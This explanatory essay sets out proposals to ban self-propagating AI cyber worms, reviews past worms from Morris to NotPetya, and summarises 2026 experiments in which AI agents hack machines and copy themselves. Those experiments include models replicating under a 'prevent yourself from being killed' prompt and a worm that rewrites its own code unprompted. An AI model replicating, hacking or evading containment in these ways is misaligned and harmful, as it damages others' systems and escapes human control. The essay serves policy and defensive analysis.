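# Banning self-propagating AI cyber agents: the proposal and the precedent of network worms

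## Computer worms and the argument for banning AI versions

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, over a network or on removable media such as a USB stick, without human action at each step. Once someone releases it, every infected machine searches for more machines to infect until the worm runs out of vulnerable targets or defenders stop it. WannaCry and NotPetya, probably the two most notorious examples, spread around the world this way in 2017. In June 2026, researchers showed in an isolated test network that a worm can also use an AI model to work out a new attack for each machine it reaches. Three months later, in *Trump and Xi Should Talk About Worms*, Howard Fei (2026) called on the United States and China to agree on limits to the use of such worms.

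Some other kinds of attack resemble worms. A virus also copies itself, but it attaches to a file or program and usually spreads when a person opens or shares that file. A botnet is a set of compromised machines that take orders from an operator. The term applies however the machines were infected, so an operator can build a botnet with a worm or with malicious e-mails. In a manual intrusion, people break into a network, explore it and spread from one machine to others inside it, which security specialists call lateral movement. They rely heavily on scripts but choose the targets themselves.

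A program is a worm if it self-propagates, meaning that it gains access to a new machine and starts a working copy of itself there without a human decision about that machine. Someone who approves each of fifty servers before a script infects it is carrying out a manual intrusion, however fast the script runs. The script would be a worm if it found and infected the servers unprompted.

### Spread, exploit and payload

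A worm needs a way into a computer, such as an exploit, which is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. Once the worm is inside, its payload does the intended harm or spying, such as encrypting files for ransom, wiping disks or stealing documents. The means of spread is the part that finds the next computer, applies the exploit, transfers a copy of the worm and starts it.

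A worm's exploit, payload and method of spreading can each change without the others. A spy working by hand can use the same exploit as a worm. The same payload can arrive by worm or by e-mail. A worm with no payload can still clog a network with its own traffic.

Security engineers often divide an attack into seven steps, using the Cyber Kill Chain, a model from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The steps are reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the attack), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and "actions on objectives", when the payload takes effect. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, find AI tools that already help with each step, though those for the last are the least mature. A self-propagating program repeats the steps in a loop. After installing itself on a machine,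 it begins reconnaissance again from there. A ban on self-propagating agents would forbid this loop but would not by itself forbid exploits, payloads or spying.

### What an AI model adds

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it act. The model reads what is on a computer, issues a command, reads the result and continues towards a goal with little or no supervision. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run without the developer's permission or oversight, because its parameters, the numbers that training produces, are publicly available.

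An ordinary worm's programmers give it a fixed set of attacks, and as Fei points out, its spread can stall where they guessed wrong about the machines it would meet. In an AI worm, the model inspects each machine and chooses or writes an attack to suit it, so patching the flaw that first let the worm in may not stop it later. If the model is open-weight, the worm can run it on machines it has captured. No company can then refuse the worm's requests or suspend its account, and shutting down one control server would not necessarily halt the copies.

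AI can also help people write worms. Fei cites the security firm Calif, whose researchers used AI to develop a worm that hijacks accounts on the messaging service WeChat through unanswered calls. The work took them about a week, when it would once have taken a larger team months. A worm written with AI's help may still carry a fixed attack, whereas the proposals below mostly concern worms or agents with a model running inside them after release.

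An autonomous attacker is not necessarily a worm. Dubber and Lazar use "military AI cyber agents" to mean fully autonomous agents that plan and carry out cyber operations. Such an agent could in principle stay permanently in a single data centre, where they argue it would be as fragile as any single robot weapon. They regard self-directed replication as the decisive difference between a runaway agent and a runaway robot, because once copies have spread across many networks, defenders have to find and remove all of them.

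### Kinds of rule

A ban on use forbids releasing a weapon, but a state may still design a worm, test it on a closed network and store it. Bans on possession and on development also cover work in laboratories, so anyone checking compliance has to look there too.

A capability limit instead restricts what AI models may be able to do, or who may have the models that can do it. The United States government imposed a limit on access in mid-2026. Csernatoni and Pawlak, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, describe an export-control directive that required Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in effect disabling the models for every customer. Companies also set capability limits for themselves. Under its safety framework, OpenAI has committed to halt further development of a model above a critical level of cyber-offence capability until it has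 specified adequate safeguards.

Any of these rules can be a legally binding treaty or a non-binding norm, which is a political promise. A state that breaks a norm damages its reputation and may face retaliation. People who favour talks with China disagree about which to seek. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends continuous dialogue and voluntary norms but warns American negotiators against binding commitments because a rival might not reciprocate.

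### Who proposes what

Fei's essay appeared in the online magazine Tech Policy Press on September 22, 2026, two days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Washington. It calls for limits on the use of "AI-enabled adaptive worms" against civilian systems and critical infrastructure. As worded, this partial ban covers neither possession of such worms nor their use against military networks.

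Fei argues mainly that AI worms endanger both the United States and China. WannaCry hit both countries, and a worm that adapts could threaten both regardless of its origin or intended target. Much of the essay is about criminals and terrorists, who could use AI worms to run tailored attacks on far more systems than a team of human operators could manage. A pledge between two governments does not bind those groups, so the essay's case for cooperation is more relevant to them. That case includes a hotline for serious AI incidents, which American and Chinese officials were already considering. Fei gives a spreading AI worm as an example of a crisis the hotline could help manage.

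The Global Call for AI Red Lines is broader and older. Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. They urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign defines a red line as a prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Its organisers want any treaty to include a clear list of prohibitions, verification that auditors can check, and an independent body to oversee it.

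Two of the campaign's examples come close to a ban on AI worms. One would prohibit "the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". At a minimum, by the campaign's account, this covers

- AI-assisted mass social engineering (tricking people into giving up their credentials) that novices can carry out,
- autonomous attacks through the full kill chain on hardened critical infrastructure, and
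- the discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws at a pace that systematically outruns patching.

The other proposal would prohibit developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". It derives from the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which Chinese and Western scientists agreed on in Beijing in 2024 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS).

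The rule Fei has in mind, a ban on releasing self-propagating agents, would combine the first example's focus on release with the second's focus on copying. The line on cyberoffensive agents restricts release, as a ban on use would, but nothing in its minimum list concerns spreading, so an agent that attacked one power station and never copied itself would breach it. The line on self-replication is a capability limit, which covers any system that is able to copy itself, even if nobody releases it and it never breaks into anything.

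The campaign has not adopted either line. Its Global Call for AI Red Lines page presents them as examples, says the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines", and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. However, offensive cyber capabilities and loss of control were among six risk areas that came up independently at every one of the campaign's workshops, and The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) has a section on each of these two.

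The Washington summit produced a hotline and a promise of talks, but no limit on worms. The White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, on the risks and benefits of AI, which the president prefers to call "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, so a fast-moving AI worm may or may not qualify. China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel in a one-page statement that Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, called light on details.

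Worms did not appear to be on the agenda for the dialogue either. On November 10, shortly before another Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

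Others have made related proposals. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reported that experts wanted the US and China to require human control over consequential cyberattacks. The industry analyst Paul Triolo has suggested that the two governments define red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations as part of a crisis-management mechanism. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says even that is too much to hope for in the next phase of talks.

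Dubber and Lazar take the danger seriously but advise against relying on a ban. They argue that offensive cyber tools are cheap, that their use is easy to deny, and that verification is hard because an exploit loses its value once its owner discloses it. They add that a ban would not stop rogue states and criminals, and might make defenders complacent. They favour non-proliferation, AI-based defences, and infrastructure that can keep running when its computers fail.

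### The argument in five premises

The danger that AI worms pose to two states gives both a reason to act, but it does not by itself show that they should ban self-propagation rather than limit how capable AI models may become. That conclusion needs an argument with five premises.

1. Negotiators can define spreading without outlawing useful software. Plenty of legitimate programs install or start copies of themselves on other machines, and security testers break into systems with the owners' consent. The premise is that a treaty or norm can separate a worm from all of these by what it does (it enters machines without permission and starts copies there with no human decision for each) and need not measure how intelligent the program is.

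2. States lose little by giving it up. A government that renounces worms keeps its hand-run intrusions, its spying and its targeted sabotage. It gives up a weapon that is hard to aim and that may come back to hurt its own companies or its allies, which is what strategists call blowback.

3. A breach becomes visible. A worm has to land on other people's machines in order to work, usually a great many of them, and sooner or later one of the owners or a security firm finds a copy. A model with forbidden abilities can sit in a data centre where no outsider ever sees it.

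4. Investigators can trace a breach to a state well enough for it to carry a cost. The standard here is lower than proof in a criminal court. It is whatever other governments need before they will name the culprit, impose sanctions or retaliate.

5. Capability limits lack these advantages. The skill that finds a flaw for an attacker also finds it for the defender who wants to patch it, so a limit is hard to draw without losing something useful. States and companies prize capability and would give it up reluctantly. A violation need leave no trace outside the building where it happens.

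The premises support one another, and the damage would depend on which one failed. If the definition were poor, governments would end up arguing about whether it covered software updates. If worms were very valuable to states, those states would refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. If outbreaks were visible but could not be attributed, nobody could be held responsible for them. The comparison with capability limits is somewhat separate, since a ban on spreading could be workable even if capability limits were too. In that case the ban would lose its claim to priority, and governments could reasonably pursue both.

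## How past worms spread beyond what their makers intended

The premise that states would lose little by giving up worms depends partly on how hard worms are to aim. The evidence on this is mostly historical, and some of the famous cases are less clear-cut than their reputation suggests. In each case, it matters what the maker intended, how far the worm spread, and when it became too late to stop it.

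### The Morris worm

In the autumn of 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year computer science graduate student at Cornell University, wrote a worm to demonstrate how poor security was on the Internet, then a research network of about 60,000 computers. Morris wanted it to spread widely without drawing attention, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991). The worm could enter a machine in four ways: through a flaw in a common mail program, through a flaw in a common program for looking up information about users, by guessing passwords, and through a feature that let people log in to a second machine without a password.

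Morris's worm checked each computer for an existing copy and normally did not install another if it found one, because several copies would slow the machine and make the worm easier to detect. Morris realised that administrators could block the worm by making clean machines report that they already had a copy, so he had it install itself anyway every seventh time it received that answer.

This rule was the mistake, because Morris had underestimated how often copies would check the same machine. If a computer received 70 checks in an hour, it would gain ten more copies, each of which would start checking other machines. Morris had also counted on ordinary shutdowns to clear out surplus copies, since switching a computer off killed the worm. But people shut these machines down only every week or two, and the worm clogged them within hours.

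Morris released the worm on November 2 from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide that it came from Cornell. When he saw how fast it was multiplying, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it. But the worm had clogged the network, and the message got through too late to help.

Nobody knows how many machines the Morris worm infected. The usual figure is 6,000, which GAO (1989), the auditing office of the United States Congress, traced to a rough extrapolation: someone reportedly took MIT's estimate that 10% of its own machines were infected and applied it to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher who surveyed users thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate and estimated losses of between $100,000 and $10 million. The worm destroyed no files, and most sites had removed it after two days, though Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident*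 describes many days of disruption to Internet connections. Experts told GAO that with slight changes the worm could have erased files, or altered them unnoticed for weeks.

People argued at the time about whether Morris had meant to release the worm. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet*, a history published by the IETF, the Internet's standards body, reports that some believed it had escaped during testing. According to the court, Morris released it deliberately and then lost control of it.

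A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the trial court sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, Morris argued that prosecutors should have had to prove that he intended to cause damage as well as to break in. The Second Circuit held that intending the unauthorised access was enough. A ban on releasing worms would follow a similar principle, in that a state would breach it by releasing a worm, whatever it expected to happen next.

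### How fast a scanning worm grows

Some later worms found their victims by random scanning, in which every infected machine sends probes to randomly chosen Internet addresses. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, model the growth of such a worm with an equation from epidemiology:

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

The symbols have these meanings:

- i is the fraction of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected at time t, from 0 to 1.
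- di/dt is the rate at which that fraction is rising.
- β is the contact rate, the average number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per unit of time, whether or not they already have the worm.
- 1 − i is the fraction of vulnerable machines still uninfected, and so the chance that a contact produces a new infection.

For a worm that scans addresses at random, β = rN/2³², where r is the number of addresses each copy probes per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2³², about 4.3 billion, is the number of possible IPv4 addresses.

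At the start, i is tiny and 1 − i is almost 1, so the number of infected machines grows exponentially, doubling every (ln 2)/β (roughly 0.69/β) seconds. Later, more of the worm's probes reach machines that are already infected, so growth slows. A graph of i against time is an S-shaped curve.

SQL Slammer, which appeared on January 25, 2003, followed this curve closely at first. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds during the first minute, which makes β about 0.08 per second. Slammer is known to have infected roughly 75,000 machines. Growing from one copy to that many takes about 16.2 doublings, which at 8.5 seconds each would take about 138 seconds.

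This figure ignores saturation, which slows a worm in two ways. First, the worm starts to run out of targets, which the equation accounts for. In the equation, Slammer infects only half of the 75,000 machines by 138 seconds, when unchecked doubling would have reached them all, and 90% by about 165 seconds. Second, the network can run out of capacity, which the equation leaves out. Slammer's copies sent so much traffic that they competed with one another for bandwidth, and growth slowed after about three minutes. The real outbreak took up to ten minutes to infect 90% of vulnerable machines.

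Ten minutes was too short for anyone to intervene. Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could. Its author couldn't have intervened either. A worm's maker can choose r when writing the code, but N depends on how many people have failed to install a patch, and the maker can't adjust a simple scanning worm after releasing it.

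Luck also matters more than the smooth curve suggests, because a worm that happens to hit several vulnerable machines early gets a head start that compounds. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues simulated 100 outbreaks of a worm like Code Red, which had infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours in July 2001. After four hours the worm had reached 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but in 95 of the 100 runs the share ranged as high as 80%. Even a maker who knew β exactly could have predicted only roughly how far the worm would spread in those four hours.

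### Slammer's damage

Slammer was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet of data. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which the company had issued a patch six months earlier. Slammer didn't have to wait for a reply from each machine it probed, as Code Red did, so only the infected machine's connection limited its speed. The average copy probed about 4,000 addresses a second in the early phase. At that rate, with 75,000 vulnerable machines, the number of infections would double about every ten seconds, which is close to the measured doubling time.

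Slammer had no payload, and all the harm came from the traffic it generated. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists disruptions including cancelled flights, interference with elections, failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network, and the loss of data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. In most cases a few infected machines had flooded their own organisation's network. About 43% of the infected addresses were in the United States, 12% in South Korea and 6% in China.

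Nobody has established who wrote Slammer or why, so nobody can say whether its effects went beyond what the author intended. Errors in the code that generated random addresses limited each copy to part of the Internet, but the copies started from different numbers and together covered all of it, so the errors did little to contain the worm. If the author wanted to hold on to the infected machines, the flood of traffic was also a mistake, because it alerted everyone. Moore and colleagues think that if the worm had stopped scanning after ten minutes, defenders would have taken hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines.

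### Conficker and Stuxnet

In 2008, a Ukrainian cybercrime group released the Conficker worm to build a botnet it could make money from. The worm spread between computers without any action by their users and infected about ten million of them. According to Halstead and Righetti's 2026 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Conficker unintentionally spread so far that it attracted the attention of security specialists worldwide and became "too hot to use". The group never used the botnet for a significant attack.

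In this case the program worked, and the botnet it built grew large enough to be a problem for its makers. A larger botnet is worth more to criminals, but it also draws more attention from the police and security companies. Halstead and Righetti's explanation for the group's restraint is second-hand, from a newspaper article published a decade later, though it fits the fact that such a large botnet went almost unused.

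Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, had the much narrower aim of sabotaging the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Its makers restricted the payload to particular industrial equipment but did not manage to restrict the spread in the same way, and copies reached many computers that had nothing to do with enrichment. The payload did nothing on most of those machines. Halstead and Righetti judge that the economic damage was relatively limited, and they could not find the source for a published figure of $2.9 billion.

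Stuxnet supports the claim that worms travel further than their makers want, even when the makers are skilled and careful. But it also suggests that a state can let a worm spread widely and still do little damage to bystanders, which weakens the case for banning self-propagation itself. A ban on releasing worms would cover Stuxnet even though it did little harm outside Iran.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

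WannaCry and NotPetya, the two worms of 2017, depended on exploits that the United States National Security Agency had developed and lost control of. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploits in April, and within two months attackers had used them in both worms. Halstead and Righetti call such tools "elite exploits", meaning that they work on more than ten million systems, need no action by the victim, and let the attacker run code with at least administrator privileges. They think these exploits are much harder to make than the other parts of a worm like WannaCry. The leak therefore gave other attackers the part they were least likely to be able to build themselves.

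WannaCry encrypted files and demanded payment, apparently to raise money for North Korea. It infected about 230,000 machines. In China, according to Fei, the national computer emergency centre counted roughly 18,000 affected addresses, and the worm disrupted universities and energy systems. In the United States, two large hospital groups had trouble operating. After about seven hours, a kill switch that the makers had accidentally left in the code stopped the outbreak.

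Because of errors in its code and payment system, the worm raised only about $250,000 in Bitcoin ransom payments. Halstead and Righetti estimate that it caused about $1 billion in economic damage, roughly 4,000 times as much.

It is less clear that WannaCry spread further than its makers wanted. Ransomware earns more if it reaches more victims, and Halstead and Righetti classify the wider economic harm as a side effect that the attackers foresaw. But Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who discovered the kill switch, suspects from flaws in the code that the worm leaked before it was ready, in which case its makers lost control before they had decided to release it. That would account for the broken payment system, but it remains an inference.

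NotPetya is a stronger example of a worm spreading beyond its intended target. Russia used it against Ukraine, where it disrupted government agencies and critical infrastructure. It then spread abroad through the internal networks of multinationals with operations in Ukraine. Fei counts at least 2,000 victim organisations in more than 60 countries. Some were in Russia. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the worm infected about 670,000 machines and caused about $10 billion in damage, a substantial part of which may have been accidental.

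Halstead and Righetti describe NotPetya as designed to confine its damage to Ukraine. Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano (2021), in *Limiting Viral Spread*, a paper on norms for automated cyber operations, instead treat it as a leading example of an operation that was not designed to limit its effects, noting that most of the damage fell outside Ukraine. The two descriptions are compatible if the attackers relied on where they started the worm and did little to stop it crossing borders afterwards. Choosing where a worm starts does little to contain it when the target's offices share a network with offices in other countries.

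The damage inside Russia matters most for the argument about blowback. Halstead and Righetti count it as unforeseen, which is plausible, since governments seldom set out to harm their own companies. But the planners have not said what they expected, and they may have foreseen some losses at home and thought the operation worth them. If so, the prospect of blowback did not deter them.

### The longer record

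Halstead and Righetti also look at all 17 major worms between 1998 and 2023, using a dataset that the researcher Tom Johansmeyer published in 2024.

| Worm | Year | Means of spread | Machines infected | Damaged data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa | 1999 | E-mail | about 100,000 | No |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | E-mail | about 50 million | Yes |
| Klez | 2001 | E-mail | about 7 million | No |
| Code Red | 2001 | Network | about 360,000 | No |
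| Nimda | 2001 | Network and e-mail | over 1.3 million | No |
| SirCam | 2001 | E-mail | about 2.3 million | Yes |
| SoBig | 2003 | E-mail | over 1 million | No |
| SQL Slammer | 2003 | Network | over 75,000 | No |
| Swen | 2003 | E-mail | about 1.5 million | No |
| Mimail | 2003 | E-mail | about 21,000 | No |
| Yaha | 2003 | E-mail | unknown | No |
| MyDoom | 2004 | E-mail | about 500,000 | No |
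| Sasser | 2004 | Network | 500,000 to 1 million | No |
| Storm Worm | 2007 | E-mail | 1 to 50 million | No |
| Conficker | 2008 | Network | about 10 million | No |
| WannaCry | 2017 | Network | about 230,000 | Yes |
| NotPetya | 2017 | Network | about 670,000 | Yes |

Thirteen of the 17 worms appeared before 2005, and individual hackers probably wrote many of those. The four since then all came from organised criminals or states. Halstead and Righetti attribute the decline mainly to better security. Microsoft introduced e-mail filtering in 2003, and by 2004 it was catching more than 90% of unwanted messages. Microsoft also began issuing patches on a regular schedule, partly in response to worms, and a change to Windows XP's default settings raised the share of up-to-date users from 5% to 90%. ILOVEYOU took about two weeks of one person's work, while Halstead and Righetti think WannaCry and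 NotPetya each needed at least a year's work at the skill level of a state.

Much of the decline, however, is in e-mail worms. Ten of the 17 spread by e-mail alone, often by persuading people to open an attachment, so many of them don't meet the strict definition of a worm. Of the seven that could spread directly over a network, four appeared between 2001 and 2004, one in 2008 and two in 2017, which is a gentler decline. Seven cases are too few to establish much of a trend, but they give less reason than all 17 do to think the danger from true worms had passed before AI arrived.

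Halstead and Righetti also acknowledge weaknesses in the dataset. It includes only worms that affected a significant number of companies and that some public source claimed did more than $800 million of damage. Many of those claims come from news sites, corporate blogs and consultancies, some of which may have had an interest in reporting large numbers. None of the figures comes with a method that anyone can check. The dataset lists $65 billion of damage for SoBig and $67 billion for MyDoom, which Halstead and Righetti consider substantial overestimates. They still think the downward trend is real, because they found no reason to believe that the exaggeration had changed over time and because independent evidence shows how many machines the early worms infected.

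The list is also hard to use for judging control because it selects for worms that got out of hand. A worm that entered one ministry's network, did its work and deleted itself would not have qualified, and outsiders might never have heard of it. The list therefore cannot show what proportion of worms escape their makers, only that the reach of those that do is often enormous.

### How bad the worst case could have been

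Halstead and Righetti argue that WannaCry and NotPetya could have been far worse with modest changes to their code. An accidental kill switch stopped WannaCry early, and NotPetya's makers were aiming at a single country. They estimate that without these limits, either attack could plausibly have caused damage on the order of $100 billion, ten times their figure for NotPetya and a hundred times their figure for WannaCry.

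All three estimates are meant as rough orders of magnitude, and they count only economic losses, not effects on health or international relations. The analysis also covers only worms that cannot rewrite their own code after release. In it, AI helps a person develop the exploit beforehand, so the $100 billion figure is neither a forecast nor an upper limit for losses from a worm with an AI model running inside it.

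### How control failed

Morris lost control of his worm through a coding error, in effect one badly chosen number. More testing might have caught it, although a few laboratory machines would probably not have reproduced the constant re-infection that overwhelmed the real network. A state with a large test range could test a worm more thoroughly than Morris could as a graduate student in 1988. But if Hutchins is right about WannaCry, a state's programmers let that worm out before they had finished it.

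NotPetya escaped through network links that its makers did not own and may not have known about, and that they could not have found by checking the code. To predict where such a worm would stop, an attacker would need an up-to-date map of the private connections between a country's businesses and the rest of the world, which many of the businesses themselves probably lack. This kind of failure is the best evidence that worms are inherently hard to aim, because better programming does not prevent it. Stuxnet's makers only partly solved the problem, by making the payload selective.

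Conficker's makers wanted a big botnet, but they misjudged how people would react, and the botnet they got was too conspicuous to use. This suggests that even attackers who want a worm to spread widely can have it spread more than is useful to them.

Unless WannaCry's release was an accident, its makers seem not to have cared where it spread. A rule against releasing worms could in principle do the most good in a case like this, where limiting the spread was technically possible but the attackers had no reason to do it. However, North Korea was already under heavy sanctions and has few computers exposed to the Internet, so it had less to fear than most states from punishment or blowback. Its worm still disrupted universities and energy systems in China, which accounts for most of North Korea's trade.

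## AI agents that copy themselves between machines

For an ordinary worm, N in the growth equation is the number of machines with at least one of the few holes its makers wrote it to exploit. For a worm that works out its attacks as it goes, N is the number of machines with any weakness it can find and exploit, including guessable passwords and careless settings, which a software update may not fix. Closing one hole still reduces N, but no longer brings it close to zero.

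Unlike ordinary worms, an AI worm also needs a computer powerful enough to run its model. Slammer could run on any machine with the right flaw, but a capable AI model usually needs a graphics processor (GPU), a specialised chip that many office computers lack. If the worm can run its model on GPUs in machines it has captured, each new infection costs the attacker almost nothing and no AI company can cut it off. Otherwise, it depends on a server that somebody can find and shut down. A convincing experiment would therefore have to show a worm finding its own computing power as well as breaking into machines.

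### An AI worm in an imitation company

The most thorough test so far dates from June 2026 and is described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues. They built a worm around an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that runs on a single GPU, and released it into a mock company network of 33 virtual machines sealed off from the Internet. The machines included Linux and Windows servers, workstations and smart devices, and each had at least one planted weakness. Some weaknesses were published software flaws, including the one WannaCry used in 2017. Others were mistakes such as default passwords.

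In each of 15 runs, the researchers started one copy of the worm, gave it no information about the network's weaknesses, and left it alone for seven days. On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and got copies of itself running on 20.4, or 62% of the network. Those copies made further copies, for about five generations in a typical run and seven at most. In one run the worm reached 27 machines through more than twenty different weaknesses, so patching any one of them would have closed only one of its routes.

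Individual attacks failed more often than they succeeded:

| Stage | Attempts | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a machine | 954 | – |
| Found the flaw | 785 | 82% |
| Gained full control | 346 | 44% |
| Started a working copy | 306 | 88% |

About 32% of attempts succeeded from start to finish. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the figure at about 37%. His figure is higher because he used a success rate of about 53% for the middle stage, in line with averages in the paper that weight every machine equally. The 32% figure weights every attempt equally, so the hard machines, which the worm attacked repeatedly, lower it.

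The worm made up for failed attempts by trying again. If each attempt had an independent 32% chance of success, at least one of three attempts on the same machine would succeed about 69% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and some machines were never compromised, but copies often broke into machines where earlier copies had failed. In about two-thirds of the failures to gain control, the model found the flaw and chose a suitable approach but wrote faulty attack code. AI models have been improving quickly at writing correct code, so this part of the failure rate will probably fall.

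Guan and colleagues also included three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm used public advisories to gain full control in 41 of 67 attempts on these machines. Organisations often take weeks or months to install a patch, and WannaCry and NotPetya both used a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. A worm that can read advisories could exploit the same kind of delay for many flaws at once.

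### What the imitation company left out

The 33 machines had no antivirus software or active firewall, and nobody responded to the attack. Every machine was vulnerable, so the worm never had to find a few weak targets among many secure ones. The researchers acknowledge this and say they were testing whether the worm could reason about realistic flaws, not whether it could survive in a defended network. They also deliberately gave it no means of hiding.

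*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a paper on attacks involving AI agents, therefore treats the experiment as better evidence of adaptation than of stealth. It lists several defences that would still block the worm's routes: dividing the network into segments, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines, and patching. Defenders would need to take several of these measures across the whole network, whereas one patch used to be enough to stop an ordinary worm.

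Human engineering also contributed a good deal to the result. On its own, the model often made mistakes when installing a copy on a new machine, so the researchers wrote software to handle most of that work. The 88% success rate at the last stage is for the model and this software together. Anyone building a similar worm would have to do comparable engineering, and the researchers have withheld the details.

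The evidence on computing power is less direct. In the main runs, the model ran on a shared pool of GPUs provided by the researchers, who had too few to give each simulated network its own. In a separate test, the worm installed and ran its model on captured GPU machines in 22 of 32 attempts. The worm can therefore supply its own computing power, but the main runs may overstate how fast it would spread if it had to do so.

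The worm sometimes rewrote its own code after an attack failed, although nobody had told it to improve itself. The researchers therefore decided not to rely on any safeguard within the worm's reach and put their containment outside the virtual machines. A state could write a geographic limit or an expiry date into an AI worm, but it would have no external containment once it released the worm on the Internet.

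### Copying a model and breaking in

Earlier experiments had mostly studied copying without hacking. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks an AI model would need to master to replicate on its own, such as obtaining computing resources and keeping a copy running. They tested five leading models and found that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, though they could do many of the tasks and were improving rapidly.

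At Fudan University in Shanghai, Xudong Pan and colleagues tested 32 models and found that 11 replicated themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". Some had as few as 14 billion parameters, according to WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). A replication counted as a success only if the copy was separate from the original and worked as well. Replicating in this way takes some command-line skill but no hacking, and a program that copies itself only where it has permission is not a worm. In later experiments, Pan found that models with a little prompting would also hack into remote computers and copy themselves there to gain resources.

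In May 2026, the security research group Palisade Research tested AI agents on hacking and copying together. The agents had to break into another computer through a flaw in a web application, install a copy of an AI model there, and start that copy as a new attacker. The copy could then attack another machine. Palisade believes this was the first documented case of AI replicating itself by hacking.

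Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, at 81% of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%. Among open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3.6-27B also reached 33%, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B reached between 6% and 19%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a rise from 6% to 81% in one year.

However, the 81% applies only to the first attack in a chain. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 run on their companies' servers and did not have their own parameters to copy, so they installed Qwen models on the machines they captured. A Qwen model would then make the next attack, with a success rate nearer 33% or lower. The rise to 81% is good evidence that leading models have become much better at hacking, but the scores of the open-weight models are more informative about a worm that has to carry its model with it.

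Palisade's tests were also easier than a real attack. A post on the blog Live in the Future points out that the target machines had GPUs able to run the model, that they ran a web application a competent administrator would have patched, and that no human reviewed the agents' commands.

### Spreading across cheap devices

A worm that needs GPUs can install its model only on machines that have them. In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman, ran several separate experiments to examine whether small models could do without GPUs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), they concluded that such models may be only months from being able to replicate across household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes.

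One experiment tested whether a model could get itself running on unfamiliar hardware. A model with nine billion parameters succeeded on eight of nine device types. In another experiment, the researchers divided a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 among 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each and individually had too little memory to hold the model. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. At that speed, a plan of 1,000 tokens, or perhaps 750 words, would take about 43 minutes to write.

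In the experiment closest to a worm, Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. Of the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole cycle of finding the other machines, copying itself and setting up a working model on each. It reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could carry out many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

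The small models did better at the setup task when each generation left notes for the next. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. An AI worm could therefore improve as it spread without any change to the model itself, whereas an ordinary worm improves only if its operator updates it.

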